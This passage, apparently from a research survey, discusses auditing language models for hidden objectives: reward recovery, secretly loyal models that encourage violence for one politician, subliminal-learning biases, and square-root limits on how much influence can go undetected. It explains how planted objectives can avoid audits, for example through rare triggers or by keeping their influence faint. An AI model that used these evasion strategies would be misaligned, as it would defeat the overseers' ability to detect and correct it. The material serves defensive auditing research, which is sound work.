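The last term depends only on the prompt, so for any given prompt, the reward ranks outputs exactly as the log-likelihood ratio between the trained and original models does. A perfectly recovered reward would also be the best possible detector of the training's effects.

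In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this ratio from samples alone. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with several from the original, and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer. The network's scores are the estimated reward. They report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the estimated and true reward across three known kinds of reward hacking, including padded answers and excessive refusals.

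Because a network's scores don't show what it rewards, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that contribute unusually strongly to the scores of hacked answers. This requires answers already known to be hacked, which an auditor looking for an unnamed objective wouldn't have.

### Two rewards that explain the same choices

Several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. Suppose a model recommends either Fanta or water, and picks Fanta 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of relating choices to rewards, says that it chooses $x_1$ over $x_2$ with probability

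$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x_1)-R(x_2))}}.$$

A reward of 2 for Fanta and 0 for everything else gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%, of choosing Fanta over water. So does a reward of 2 for any sugary drink. Observing another thousand choices between Fanta and water would not change the odds between these two explanations. Giving 1 point for the brand and 1 for the sugar would fit just as well, as would any other split that adds up to 2.

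To distinguish a reward for the brand from a reward for sugar, the auditor can ask a question on which the two predict different answers, such as a choice between sugar-free Fanta and lemonade. The brand reward predicts Fanta 88% of the time, and the sugar reward predicts it 12% of the time. Each choice of Fanta therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the brand reward by $e^2$, about 7.4, and three in a row multiply them by about 400.

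Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Insights from the Inverse*, an early application to language models. Their method looks for a reward that scores non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin. It classified text as toxic or not with 84% accuracy using a model with 70 million parameters, and 89% using one with 410 million. In the main experiment, however, they appear to have trained the reward on comments that people had labelled, as a stand-in for perfect outputs, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method recovers a reward from a model's own text.

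Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of the saved functions classified text about equally well but gave it quite different rewards. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength, since a developer can choose the version that suits a particular use. An auditor can't choose in this way, because an audit has to find out what this particular model pursues.

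### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, respond to the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. They represent each output $x$ by a list of features $\phi(x)$, taken from a language model's internal states, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum, $R_\theta(x)=\theta^\top\phi(x)$. Before seeing any data, each weight has a normal distribution around zero. They then collect pairs of outputs to the same prompts, with $x_i^+$ from a trained model and $x_i^-$ from the original, and treat the trained model's output as the preferred one. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and $\alpha$ a fixed scale, the posterior is

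$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_i \sigma\!\left(\alpha\,\theta^\top\left[\phi(x_i^+)-\phi(x_i^-)\right]\right).$$

A wide posterior means many different rewards fit the data. The exact posterior is intractable, so the method approximates it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. The data is divided into five rounds, and each round starts from the result of the one before.

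In the main experiment, the researchers trained small open models with a toxicity classifier as the reward, then tried to recover that reward from continuations of about 20 tokens. With Llama 3.2 1B, the recovered reward scored the trained model's output above the original's in 75% of pairs and separated toxic from non-toxic text with an AUC of 0.83. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, these figures rose to 77% and 0.92. On a helpfulness dataset, they were about 73% and 0.70 for both models.

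The best evidence that the reward is useful comes from training a fresh model on it. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier.

Bou and colleagues also claim that the five rounds reduce ambiguity. They measure the size of the posterior by its log-determinant, which fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five, while accuracy on pairs stayed at about 75%. The fall looks large partly because the log-determinant adds up small changes over many weights. If the features are the 2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B's internal state, the typical weight's variance fell by only 29%.

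A more serious objection is that this measure can fall while the ambiguity remains. In the Fanta example, choices between Fanta and water determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. An approximation that treats the weights as independent cannot represent a known sum with an unknown difference. As the data accumulate, the usual fitting method estimates each weight at about 1 point with growing certainty, and predicts with growing confidence that the model will choose sugar-free Fanta over lemonade half the time. The auditor would see the posterior shrink even though no question had distinguished the brand from the sugar.

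The posterior may still help detect unusual outputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the estimated reward identified the affected outputs with an AUC of 0.86–0.88, compared with 0.55–0.58 for a toxicity classifier. But when the reward is a weighted sum of features, its variance automatically grows as the features move away from their average. This probably explains most of the 0.989 correlation between the variance and a standard measure of how unusual a text is. An auditor can therefore use high variance to flag text that is unlike the training data, but not to identify a second plausible objective.

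### Prompts and rewards compared

In theory, a prompt is easier to identify than a reward. If an auditor knows which model wrote the outputs, and a prompt caused the behaviour, only that prompt reaches the minimum loss. Even answers to unrelated questions can identify it if there are enough of them. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and tries to narrow them down by giving failures a special role in the fitting. The ratio formula determines the reward on prompts that the auditor has sampled thoroughly, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. But it doesn't determine what the model would prefer on other prompts, which the auditor needs to know to identify the objective.

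Estimating a reward requires less access because it needs only outputs from the target and a reference, with another model supplying the features. It could therefore work on a closed model. It also doesn't assume that a short text can describe the objective. But the method in *The Alignment Auditor* doesn't put the objective into words. The paper tested it on objectives known in advance, toxicity and helpfulness, and checked the recovered reward against the model that had supplied the original one.

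Neither approach has recovered an objective trained into a model that conceals it. SALVE's hidden preferences came from prompts, steering vectors or selected data, and the experiments with rewards used ordinary training goals that the models had not been trained to hide. Concealment might matter less here than in an interrogation, because neither method involves questioning the target about itself. When an auditor runs SALVE with a reference model, that model, not the target, describes the soft prompt in words.

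The trained Haiku would be a harder test for other reasons. A reward estimated from its outputs would probably favour chocolate in recipes and extra stanzas in poems, and Team 4 had already started a list of such preferences without finding their cause. A prompt could tell the original Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, but that model had never read the documents about the fictional Oxford study, so it would not add chocolate unless the prompt also listed the errors. SALVE's prompts are limited to 256 word-pieces, about five for each of the 52 errors.

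## Objectives that act rarely or faintly

All of these methods need outputs that the hidden objective has affected. If an objective acts only in rare circumstances, it may affect none of the outputs an auditor collects, and then no way of combining them will help. Joint analysis ought to do best when an objective acts faintly, affecting many outputs slightly.

### A loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models designed to act on their hidden objective only rarely. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group, and if the loyalty is narrow, the model does so only under specific conditions. These models favour one politician, whom the paper does not name. If a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encourage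 the user, even towards violence or sabotage. In every other conversation they should behave like ordinary assistants.

They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) on 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, the conditions hold and the assistant encourages the user. The others are near misses, in which the assistant refuses because the user has no extreme intent or supports a different politician. A penalty during training kept the models' answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original models.

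On new conversations that met the conditions, all three models encouraged the user about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations about the intended politician without extreme intent, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Much of this precision came from the near misses in the training data. A 7B model trained without them also encouraged 19% of extreme users who supported someone else, mostly politicians who resembled the intended one, and 39% of extreme users who were against the intended one.

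### Audits with more and more knowledge

Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques on the models. They asked directly about a secret loyalty, prefilled the answer, prefilled a private scratchpad, removed the chat format, and had the model write the user's turns. They repeated all five at several levels of auditor knowledge. At level 1 the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives, and at level 2 that they can have secret loyalties. At level 3 the auditor also knows the conditions that activate the loyalty. At level 4 the auditor knows the politician's name instead, and at the last level both.

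For each combination of model, technique and level, the researchers wrote ten prompts and sampled each three times, for 30 completions. A judge model read each completion by itself, and they checked every flagged completion by hand. At levels 1 to 3, no completion from any model revealed the loyalty. Finding none in 30 completions is consistent with a rate of up to 9.5% on those prompts. But each model produced 450 completions across the five techniques and three levels, which would lower the bound to about 0.7% if they were independent.

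Each cell in the table gives the number of revealing completions out of 150, with all five techniques combined, once the auditor knew who the politician was. The last three rows are for 7B models from a second experiment, in which the researchers diluted the planted conversations with ordinary ones.

| Model | Politician known | Politician and conditions known |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained originals | 0 | 0 |
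| 1.5B | 7 | 7 |
| 7B | 5 | 20 |
| 32B | 9 | 25 |
| 7B, 12.5% planted data | 1 | 6 |
| 7B, 6.25% planted data | 1 | 3 |
| 7B, 3.125% planted data | 0 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger describe detection with the politician's name as low, at 3–6% of completions for the three main models. But applying the any-flag rule to each model's whole set of completions would have caught all three, because each revealed its loyalty at least five times in 150 completions and the untrained originals never did.

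However, this depends on the manual check, which used the true details of the loyalty. Models often invent a secret loyalty when a question presupposes one, and 35 of the 106 completions the judge flagged across all the audits were false alarms. An auditor who did not already know the conditions would have struggled to tell invented loyalties from the real one.

Petri, the auditing agent, did no better. The researchers ran it 20 times for each model and level. At levels 1 to 3 the loyalty never activated in its conversations, and even when it had the politician's name, its scores for the trained models stayed close to those for the originals. When Petri also had the conditions, it activated the loyalty in 40–50% of its audits of the main models. But the untrained 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 such audits, compared with eight for the trained version. An auditor who couldn't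 compare the two might have flagged the wrong model.

### More samples from the wrong prompts

Suppose that the conditions hold in a share $c$ of the auditor's conversations, that the model then shows the behaviour at rate $r$, and that it misfires at rate $m$ in the others. The share of conversations that show the behaviour is

$$p = cr + (1-c)m.$$

With $r$ at 70%, three suitable conversations give a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. If no conversations are suitable, $c$ is zero and $p$ equals $m$, so further sampling only measures the misfire rate more precisely.

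Misfires could reveal the objective, but mainly to an auditor who already suspects the right politician. The 7B model misfired in three of 200 conversations that concerned this politician without extreme intent, so another 200 such conversations would probably include at least one misfire. Misfires should be much rarer in conversations about recipes or soft drinks.

Adding up scores can't solve this problem either. If an output is equally probable with and without the loyalty, its log-likelihood ratio is zero, so adding more such outputs provides no evidence. In practice the ratios are not exactly zero, because fine-tuning slightly changes a model's probabilities everywhere. On ordinary user conversations, the trained 7B model differed from the original by an average of 0.0043 nats per word-piece. At that rate, thirty answers of 200 word-pieces each would contain roughly 26 nats, ample evidence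 that the two models differ. But an auditor needs both models' exact probabilities to use all of this evidence, and it may show only that someone has fine-tuned the model.

The auditor can instead test many hypotheses about the conditions and the politician. When Lamerton and Roger gave the five techniques full knowledge but swapped in the names of four other politicians, the 7B model revealed a loyalty in 2–4 of 50 completions for each wrong name and in 9 of 50 for the right one. Comparing rates between sets of outputs can therefore confirm a suspicion. But searching this way through 50 politicians and 20 possible conditions, with 20 Petri audits for each pair, would take 20,000 audits. The researchers call a brute-force search prohibitive and recommend ranking the candidates by how plausible a threat they are.

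These models may be harder to audit than models with a real loyalty would be. In the three models trained on diluted data, the loyalty activated in 56–65% of the test conversations, but in only three of Petri's 60 audits with full knowledge. It seems partly tied to the style of the synthetic conversations, so it would presumably also fail to activate for many real users who met the conditions. An attacker with better training data could make it activate more reliably, which would help an auditor who knew the conditions to trigger it, but not one who didn't.

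### Inspecting the training data

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random transcripts from each diluted dataset and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each was, from 1 to 5. The prompt did not mention loyalties or politicians. In the dataset with 12.5% planted conversations, five of the seven top-rated transcripts were planted. Three of five were planted in the 6.25% dataset, and one of three in the 3.125% dataset.

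This works because the training data contain the prompts that trigger the behaviour. An extreme supporter of the politician may almost never appear in an auditor's own conversations, but whoever planted the loyalty had to include many such users for the model to learn from. Even in the most diluted dataset, 100 random transcripts have a 96% chance of including at least one planted conversation. A single transcript also shows the whole behaviour, so a monitor can judge the transcripts one at a time.

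Joint analysis could still help to separate planted transcripts from false alarms. If the rates in the most diluted dataset held for 1,000 transcripts, the monitor would give about 30 the top rating, of which about ten would be planted, and the same politician would appear in all ten. (One hit in three is very thin evidence for such rates.)

The method requires access to the training data, which outside auditors rarely have, and an attacker may be able to evade it. Subliminal learning can plant a preference through number sequences that contain nothing for a monitor to flag. A monitor might also have much less to find if the attacker planted a simple trigger, which took far less data than the loyalty. Fewer than 1,000 examples were enough to train a backdoor that made the same 7B model respond to one fixed phrase with another every time.

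### How much a faint influence can add up to

A faint objective has the opposite weakness, since each output adds a little evidence. Let $P_0$ be the normal distribution of outputs, and suppose that the target draws a small share $\varepsilon$ of its outputs from another distribution $P_1$, which serves the objective. Its outputs then follow $P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P_0 + \varepsilon P_1$. If we expand the KL divergence for small $\varepsilon$, the terms proportional to $\varepsilon$ cancel because probabilities add up to one, which leaves

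$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\varepsilon\,\|\,P_0) \approx \frac{C\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad C = \sum_x \frac{\left(P_1(x)-P_0(x)\right)^2}{P_0(x)}.$$

The constant $C$ measures how unusual the influenced outputs are. For $k$ independent outputs, the divergences add up to $kC\varepsilon^2/2$. If the size of the influence per output, $\varepsilon$, stays fixed, this total grows without limit as the auditor collects more outputs, and the best test's error rates fall towards zero.

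To stay hidden, the influence per output has to shrink as the number of outputs grows. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how well any test can do with a given KL divergence. Applied to the total, it gives

$$\text{false-positive rate} + \text{miss rate} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sqrt{Ck}.$$

A useless test has error rates that add up to 1. If $\varepsilon = a/\sqrt{k}$ for some constant $a$, then $k$ cancels and the right-hand side is $1-a\sqrt{C}/2$ however many outputs the auditor reads. If $a$ is small enough, this is close to 1, so every test is close to useless. The total influence, $k\varepsilon$, is then $a\sqrt{k}$. The total influence a model can exert without detection therefore grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of outputs.

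Suppose a normal model recommends Fanta in 10% of its answers about soft drinks, and the auditor knows this figure and counts the recommendations. The table shows how many extra recommendations there must be for a test with a 5% false-positive rate to detect them half the time.

| Answers | Extra recommendations | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 49 | 0.49% |
| 1,000,000 | 493 | 0.049% |

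A model that is trying to hide an objective can exert only 100 times as much total influence undetected over a million answers as over 100. This limit grows as $\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ answers, the same factor by which joint analysis improved a weak detector.

Researchers in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent objects such as pictures, call this result the square-root law. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, gives the rule of thumb that the amount an imperfect system can securely hide grows only with the square root of the size of the cover, the object that carries the message. For example, a cover with four times as many elements can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection (*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, 2021). *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports experiments that agree closely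 with the law under four detection methods. For a hidden objective, the outputs that an auditor reads correspond to the cover, and the objective's influence on them corresponds to the message.

### When the auditor does not know what is normal

The derivation assumes that the detector knows the normal distribution $P_0$. Detection is harder if the auditor has to estimate $P_0$ from a reference model, but not much harder if the reference is good. If the auditor estimates the normal Fanta rate from as many reference answers as target answers, the figures in the table rise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, to 7, 70 and 698, but still grow with the square root.

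The law no longer holds if the reference might be wrong. Suppose harmless changes between two versions of a model can move the Fanta rate by one percentage point in either direction. The auditor then has to tolerate a one-point difference, however precisely it is measured. A hidden objective could therefore add 100 undetected recommendations in 10,000 answers and 10,000 in a million, so the hidden total grows in proportion to the number of answers. An auditor who compares a new model with its predecessor usually has this problem.

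*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) describes a similar exception to the square-root law, in which two parties communicate secretly over a noisy channel while a jammer keeps the detector unsure of the distribution of its observations. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises treating the law with caution, because the proofs rest on fairly restrictive assumptions and other models of steganography allow linear growth.

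Linear growth is also possible when the detector knows the normal distribution exactly. Ker contrasts the imperfect systems that follow the law with perfect ones, whose capacity is linear. A perfect system leaves the distribution of covers unchanged, so the detector has nothing to find. Similarly, a model could recommend Fanta in 10% of its answers, as the reference does, but almost always to children. The overall count would look normal, so only an auditor who sorted the answers by the user's age would notice.

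Judging each answer separately can fail in such cases even if the objective decides every answer. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that a hidden rule can decide nearly all of a model's outputs on a task while a monitor of single outputs flags almost none of them. They did not try analysing the outputs jointly, which might have found the rule if someone had thought to compare the outcomes with the right feature of the inputs.

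The law also applies only to the outputs that the auditor reads. A narrow loyalty can have a large effect on a few conversations with real users while barely changing the auditor's sample.

### Copying the difference into a small adapter

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei and colleagues planted stealthy biases that appear in a model's text only when the relevant topic comes up. Planting them also slightly shifted the model's word probabilities on all other prompts. Their method, D2D, makes this faint trace strong enough to appear in text.

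The researchers planted the biases through a form of subliminal learning. One copy of Llama 3.2 3B received a system prompt such as "If asked what your favorite soda is, always answer Fanta". A second copy, without this prompt, learned to match the first copy's word probabilities on number sequences. The researchers stopped the training while the bias was still stealthy. They chose Fanta because the original model did not already favour it.

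The auditor receives the biased model and the model it came from, but no information about the bias. D2D freezes the original model and attaches a cartridge, a set of learned numbers that its attention layers treat like a few extra word-pieces before every prompt. The auditor then trains only the cartridge, on 5,000 everyday instructions, to make the original model's word probabilities match those of the suspect. If $\pi_B$ is the suspect and $\pi_\alpha$ the original with its cartridge, the training minimises

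$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_B(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid q)\big)\right].$$

Finally, the auditor uses any black-box method to investigate the original model with the cartridge attached. The cartridge resembles the soft prompts in SALVE, but it is trained on the suspect's probabilities instead of sampled text, and an auditing agent finds out what it contains by asking ordinary questions.

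Talaei and colleagues used Petri and the investigator from *AuditBench*. The table shows how often each named the planted preference in 30 independent sessions. For comparison, the researchers also copied the difference into a LoRA adapter and into a full copy of the model.

| Model under audit | Owl, Petri | Owl, investigator | Fanta, Petri | Fanta, investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biased model itself | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
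| Original with cartridge | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| Original with LoRA | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
| Full copy | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

With 30 sessions, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 18 points, but chance is unlikely to explain either of Petri's increases with the cartridge.

### Why a larger adapter does worse

The larger adapters did learn the preference. When asked directly about soft drinks, the model with LoRA named Fanta 70% of the time and the full copy did so 74% of the time, compared with 50% for the biased model. But they also learned to keep the preference out of answers on other subjects, so it was about as hard to find as before.

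Talaei and colleagues explain this by splitting the change in the model's probabilities into two parts. The first is the bias, which raises the probability of the same few words on many prompts, so a small number of components can describe it. The second is the other changes from fine-tuning, which are diffuse and take many components to describe. On unrelated prompts, these diffuse changes happen to counteract the bias and mask it. An adapter with limited capacity can keep only the most important components, so it loses much of the diffuse part that masked the bias.

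The bias concentration ratio, $b_k/b$, measures this effect. Here $b$ is the average push towards the biased words on unrelated prompts, and $b_k$ is the push that remains after compressing the change to its $k$ strongest components. In an invented example, the bias pushes "Fanta" up by 1 unit and the diffuse part pushes it down by 0.8, for a net push of 0.2. A small adapter that keeps the whole bias but only a quarter of the diffuse part gives a net push of 0.8, so the ratio is 4. A full copy keeps both parts and has a ratio of 1.

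This account fits some of the evidence well. In the owl model, the eight strongest components contained 86% of the push towards owl-related words but only 51% of the total change. The account also predicts that an adapter can be too small to hold the bias. Among cartridges equivalent to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 word-pieces, the effect was strongest at an intermediate size, 16.

But limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also tried LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256, where a lower rank means a smaller adapter, and Petri's success rate stayed between 33% and 47% at every rank. If capacity were decisive, one of the low ranks should have worked about as well as the cartridge.

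Talaei and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to how closely the cartridge matches the way they planted the bias. A system prompt influences a model through the same attention entries that a cartridge replaces, so a cartridge can reproduce the prompt's effect almost directly, whereas LoRA has to imitate it by changing weights. If this is right, D2D may do worse on biases that did not come from a system prompt. They say that data poisoning, backdoors and direct edits to the weights may spread a bias over many components, and they leave such cases to future work. Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty would be a difficult case, because they trained it on conversations and penalised changes on ordinary prompts.

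### How far the result extends

D2D did not depend on the wording of the system prompt. When Talaei and colleagues described the owl and Fanta without naming them, D2D still raised Petri's success rate from 20% to 100% for the owl and from 30% to 100% for Fanta. On Qwen3 4B, where the biases were already harder to find, the rates rose from 12% to 40% for the owl and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

The method also worked after further training. The researchers trained the owl model on mathematics problems until its accuracy on them rose from 68.5% to 78.5%, and Petri still found the owl preference through a cartridge in 28 of 30 sessions. Before the extra training, Petri had found the preference in every session of this experiment, but in 70% of sessions in the main one, so the results seem to vary quite a lot between runs or checkpoints.

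D2D needs the suspect model's word probabilities and a copy of the model it was made from, so it is not a black-box method. A company that commissioned a fine-tuned model would have both, but most outside auditors would not. An auditor would also want to run D2D on a model with harmless fine-tuning, since a cartridge could amplify a harmless habit just as well as a planted one.

The theory applies to a strong bias that something else masks. If the bias is weak everywhere, it may not be among the strongest components, and a small adapter would then drop it. Talaei and colleagues reply that such a small deviation is unlikely to affect what the model does. That is reasonable for a single answer, but a company may deploy a model to millions of users, and small effects add up. In the Fanta example, influencing one answer in 2,000 adds about 500 recommendations per million answers, and an auditor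 who knew the normal rate exactly would still miss the influence half the time.

### Why one successful session is not enough

Talaei and colleagues report the share of successful sessions rather than a best-of-$n$ result because their auditing agents often named biases that nobody had planted. A best-of-$n$ rule would flag a model if any session named a bias. The most common unplanted bias was a preference for nuclear energy, which appeared in about 25% of sessions on both the owl and the Fanta models and was the only conclusion in about 60% of those sessions. At a 25% rate, a best-of-$n$ rule applied to 30 sessions would almost certainly flag any model as favouring nuclear energy.

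Counting how often each answer recurs is more reliable, and it is a form of joint analysis. On the biased model itself, Petri named owls in 37% of sessions and nuclear energy in 25%. If each session named one bias and the sessions were independent, owls would lead in only about three quarters of new sets of 30 sessions. If Petri named owls in 70% of sessions, as it did with the cartridge, and nuclear energy stayed at 25%, owls would almost always lead. Running the same sessions on the original Llama would also help, because a preference for nuclear energy that appeared there too could not have come from the fine-tuning.

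The researchers suggest that an auditor who does not know the best cartridge size should try all five and report the strongest result. This reintroduces a milder form of the problem, so the auditor should run the same procedure on a harmless model before deciding how strong a result has to be.
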